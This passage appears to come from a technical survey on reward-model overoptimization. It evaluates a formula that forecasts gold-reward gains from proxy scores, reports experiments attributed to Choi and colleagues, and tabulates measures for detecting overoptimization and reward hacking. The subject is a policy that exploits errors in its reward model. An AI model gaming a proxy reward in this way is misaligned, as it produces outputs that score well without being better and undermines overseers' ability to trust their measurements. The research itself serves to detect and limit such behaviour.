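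A is positive if higher-scoring responses are better on average. B is negative if responses far from the average score, in either direction, tend to be worse. The second term in B corrects for skew in the scores. A reward model that is accurate for ordinary responses but overrates extreme ones would have a positive A and a negative B.

In the earlier example with three equally likely responses, the proxy rewards were 0, 1 and 2 and the gold rewards were 0, 1 and 0.5, so A = 0.289 and B = −0.25.

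| β | KL (nats) | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.061 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.082 | 0.077 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.070 | 0.051 |

The forecast is nearly exact at 0.08 nats but too optimistic at 0.66 nats. It correctly predicts a decline here only because the curve for three responses is unusually simple.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They estimated the coefficients from 30% of the items and predicted the effect of reweighting the rest by up to 0.10 nats. For summaries, they first used one person's ratings as the proxy and other people's as the truth. The average gain at 0.10 nats was 0.215 rating points, and the average prediction error was 0.017. Using A alone gave an error of 0.031. With GPT-4o's scores as the proxy, the gain was 0.068 and the error was 0.012. Standard curve-fitting methods did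 about as well when they had the same information, so the formula's main advantage is that it is easy to interpret.

But the range is very small. Best-of-2 already has a KL of 0.19 nats for long responses, and gold reward peaked at several nats or more in most of the language-model experiments. Choi and colleagues say that a negative B indicates slowing gains and doesn't forecast a later fall. B is also hard to estimate. Between 25% and 53% of its confidence intervals included zero, depending on the dataset.

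The forecast did much worse for a trained policy. Choi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and used a second reward model in place of human raters. They estimated the gain by reweighting a fixed set of 32 responses per prompt by how much more likely training had made each one. At an average KL of 0.04 nats, the policy gained 0.021 points, about half of the 0.042 that an exponential tilt would have gained at the same KL. The forecast's average error was 0.017, hardly better than the 0.021 from predicting no gain. A measure based on ideal optimization can therefore predict a trained policy's gain poorly, even when the policy is this close to the reference.

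### The measures side by side

The table covers all the measures, including the two divergences.

| Measure | What it needs | Where it has worked | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample count | a record of n | best-of-N on one reward model | pressure that builds up over rounds of training |
| Training steps | a record of the run | repeated runs of the same recipe | differences in learning rate, model and reward |
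| KL divergence | probabilities under both models | one method, reward model and starting policy | direction of movement, and rare responses made common |
| Chi-squared divergence | density ratios, including very rare large ones | worst-case bounds for best-of-N | hard to estimate for trained policies, and inflated by harmless habits |
| Proxy gain or equivalent n | proxy scores for both policies | rough comparison of PPO with best-of-N | keeps rising after gold reward peaks |
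| Spread of proxy scores | many scored responses per prompt | deciding when to stop best-of-N | wrong answers that score higher on average |
| Disagreement | several reward models, preferably pretrained separately | reducing overoptimization in best-of-N and PPO | errors that all the models share |
| Outliers in a reward model's representation | a specially trained reward model | detecting known kinds of hacking in PPO | hacks that look ordinary, and good responses that look unusual |
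| Number of comparisons | the size and variety of the training data | predicting the highest gold reward from selection | where the decline begins, and systematic errors in the labels |
| Repeated human ratings | at least two ratings per response | reweighting up to 0.10 nats | larger movements, and changes specific to training |
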